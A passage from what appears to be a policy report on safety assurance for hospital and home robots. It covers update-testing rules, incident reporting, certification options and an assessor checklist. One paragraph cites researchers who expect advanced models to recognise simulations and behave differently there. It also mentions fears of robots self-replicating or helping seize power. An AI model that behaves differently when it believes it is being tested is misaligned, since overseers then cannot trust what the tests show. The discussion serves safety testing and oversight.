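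| Security repair that doesn't affect movement or decisions | Supplier's standard tests, then one robot before the others |
| New planner or VLA, with the same monitor and limits | Ward's decision tests, a sample of staged hazards and 300 supervised deliveries |
| New monitor, balance controller or stop function | The whole trial |
| New hand, sensor or battery | Every contact, stopping and fall test that the part could affect, then 300 supervised deliveries |
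| Task outside the limits, new ward or new group of users | New hazard list, then the trial from stage 2 |
| A fall, a serious injury or a newly discovered hazard | Investigation and repair, then the whole trial |

If it isn't clear which row applies, the hospital should use the stricter one. Several minor updates can add up to a major change, so at least once a year the hospital should compare the current robot with the one it originally approved. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor recalibration and altered cloud services among the relevant changes. The hospital may never hear about these unless the contract requires the supplier to announce them.

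When a robot needs an urgent security repair, both leaving the old fault in place and installing an untested update could be dangerous. If a ward has enough staff to manage without the robot, it can stay at its charger until the tests are finished.

### Reporting in aviation and on the ground

American pilots have good reason to report their own mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

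The FAA has added protection for information that companies and other groups share voluntarily through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership that includes a Drone Safety Team. AVweb reports that this information will generally be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, unless it concerns matters such as crime, reckless conduct or deliberate falsification.

Ground robots seem to have nothing comparable. The public incident databases rely heavily on news reports. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) records that a humanoid hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 that thrashed during a test and nearly injured technicians. AI software wrote the explanations of why each event counts as an incident. The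 Federation of American Scientists considers such databases more suitable for public accountability than for government use.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses compulsory and voluntary reports. For robots, it would make sense to require reports of serious injuries and to accept reports of near misses in confidence. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises companies to start by integrating their legal and engineering work on incidents. This matters because an engineer may not report a near miss if the company's lawyers fear the report will be used in court.

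Confidentiality can also hide a pattern of accidents from patients. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) argues that accidents are preventable when people discuss them openly and experts examine them. In aviation, publishing reports without names would allow open discussion while preserving confidentiality. This is harder with ward robots because there are so few that readers would know which hospital had the humanoid.

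### Who or what should need approval?

One option is to certify each robot model. A specialist laboratory could drop a 70 kg robot onto an instrumented dummy, which a hospital has no equipment to do, and would need to do so only once per model. Common tests would also help buyers compare products. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a common performance test proposed by the American standards institute. But a certificate for a model can't show that the robot is safe in a particular place.

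Makers also worry about cost and delay. If each approval took six months, a maker with quarterly updates would always be selling old software, and a start-up would pay as much for the tests as a company with thousands of customers. Patients would also wait longer for fixes. These are good reasons to certify only what stays the same between updates, such as the stop functions, the contact limits and the runtime monitor.

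Approving each workplace separately would match the risk better, because the reviewer could measure the corridor and see the patients. The main objection is the time it would take. Stages 2 to 4 of the ward trial need a supervisor beside the robot for about 1,260 hours, so 100 hospitals would spend 126,000 hours on largely the same work. Abeywickrama (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, describes plans for reusable assurance patterns, which could let each hospital test only what differs from the last one. However, separate approval is unlikely to work for robots in homes, because nobody is likely to inspect every home.

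Licensing operators has a precedent in the proposed American drone rules, which would make an organisation responsible for its flights. The operator controls staffing, updates and withdrawal from service, and a regulator can revoke its licence. But even a well-run operator, such as a hospital, can't inspect the internal workings of a VLA. In a home, the owner isn't a professional operator, so the licence would have to go to the company that monitors and updates the robots.

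Liability and insurance cause the least delay because nobody has to approve the robot before it is sold. Makers know their own products best, and insurers could charge more for robots that can fall over. But compensation comes after the injury, and insurers would struggle to set fair prices for humanoids without knowing how often they injure people.

The best combination for hospitals is probably a certificate for the robot's fixed safety functions and a shorter trial on each ward. For homes, licensing the company that runs the service and requiring it to carry insurance and report incidents seems more realistic than inspections. Relying on insurance alone would mean testing the robots on the first few thousand households.

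### Calls for a field of physical AI safety

All these schemes need people who can test robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* reports that companies developing robot models and humanoids had raised over $18.7 billion by mid-2026, while dedicated funding for their safety, to the institute's knowledge, "rounds to zero". This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because makers also pay safety engineers out of their general budgets.

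The institute's better argument is that makers have to fix frequent failures to sell their robots but have less reason to look for rare harms in robots that pass their tests. The institute plans 12-week fellowships with access to real robots, two workshops a year and a free online course in 2027. Training takes time, so these programs won't help a hospital that has to decide about a robot next month.

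Alt and colleagues want Convergent Robotics to test real robots from the start by trying to make them behave dangerously. They expect advanced models to recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. That is still a prediction for robot models, but simulators are known to model physical contact poorly, which is enough reason to test real robots.

Both groups also worry about much larger dangers, such as robots that build copies of themselves or help a few people seize power. Approving individual machines would do little to reduce those dangers. The institute's more ordinary research topics would help an assessor sooner. They include whether safe behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, and how a monitor can detect that a robot is in a situation it can't handle.

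### A checklist for an assurance regime

Whoever runs the regime, an assessor should be able to see the following:

| Subject | What the assessor should see |
|---|---|
| Use and place | Written limits on the job, the place, the hours and the people present |
| Decisions | Results for the exact model, with separate counts of missed hazards, mishandled hazards and needless refusals |
| Contact and falls | Measurements at the highest speed and force that the safety functions permit |
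| Drones | Estimates of the risk to people below and to other aircraft |
| Stopping | A stop that people nearby can use, or a safe landing plan for a drone |
| Fleets | A test in which every machine loses its link or needs help at once |
| Security | Attempts to take control, including through the maker's cloud |
| Supervision | A named person for each job at every hour, and measured response times |
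| Privacy | What the machine records, who sees it and how bystanders find out |
| Updates | A rule that links each kind of change to the tests it requires |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports of serious injuries and a confidential channel for near misses |
| Investigation | An independent investigator with access to the logs |
| Withdrawal | Thresholds fixed in advance and a person with the power to act on them |
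| Compensation | Insurance that covers bystanders as well as owners and staff |
| Cost | Who pays for the assessment, and which results other sites can reuse |
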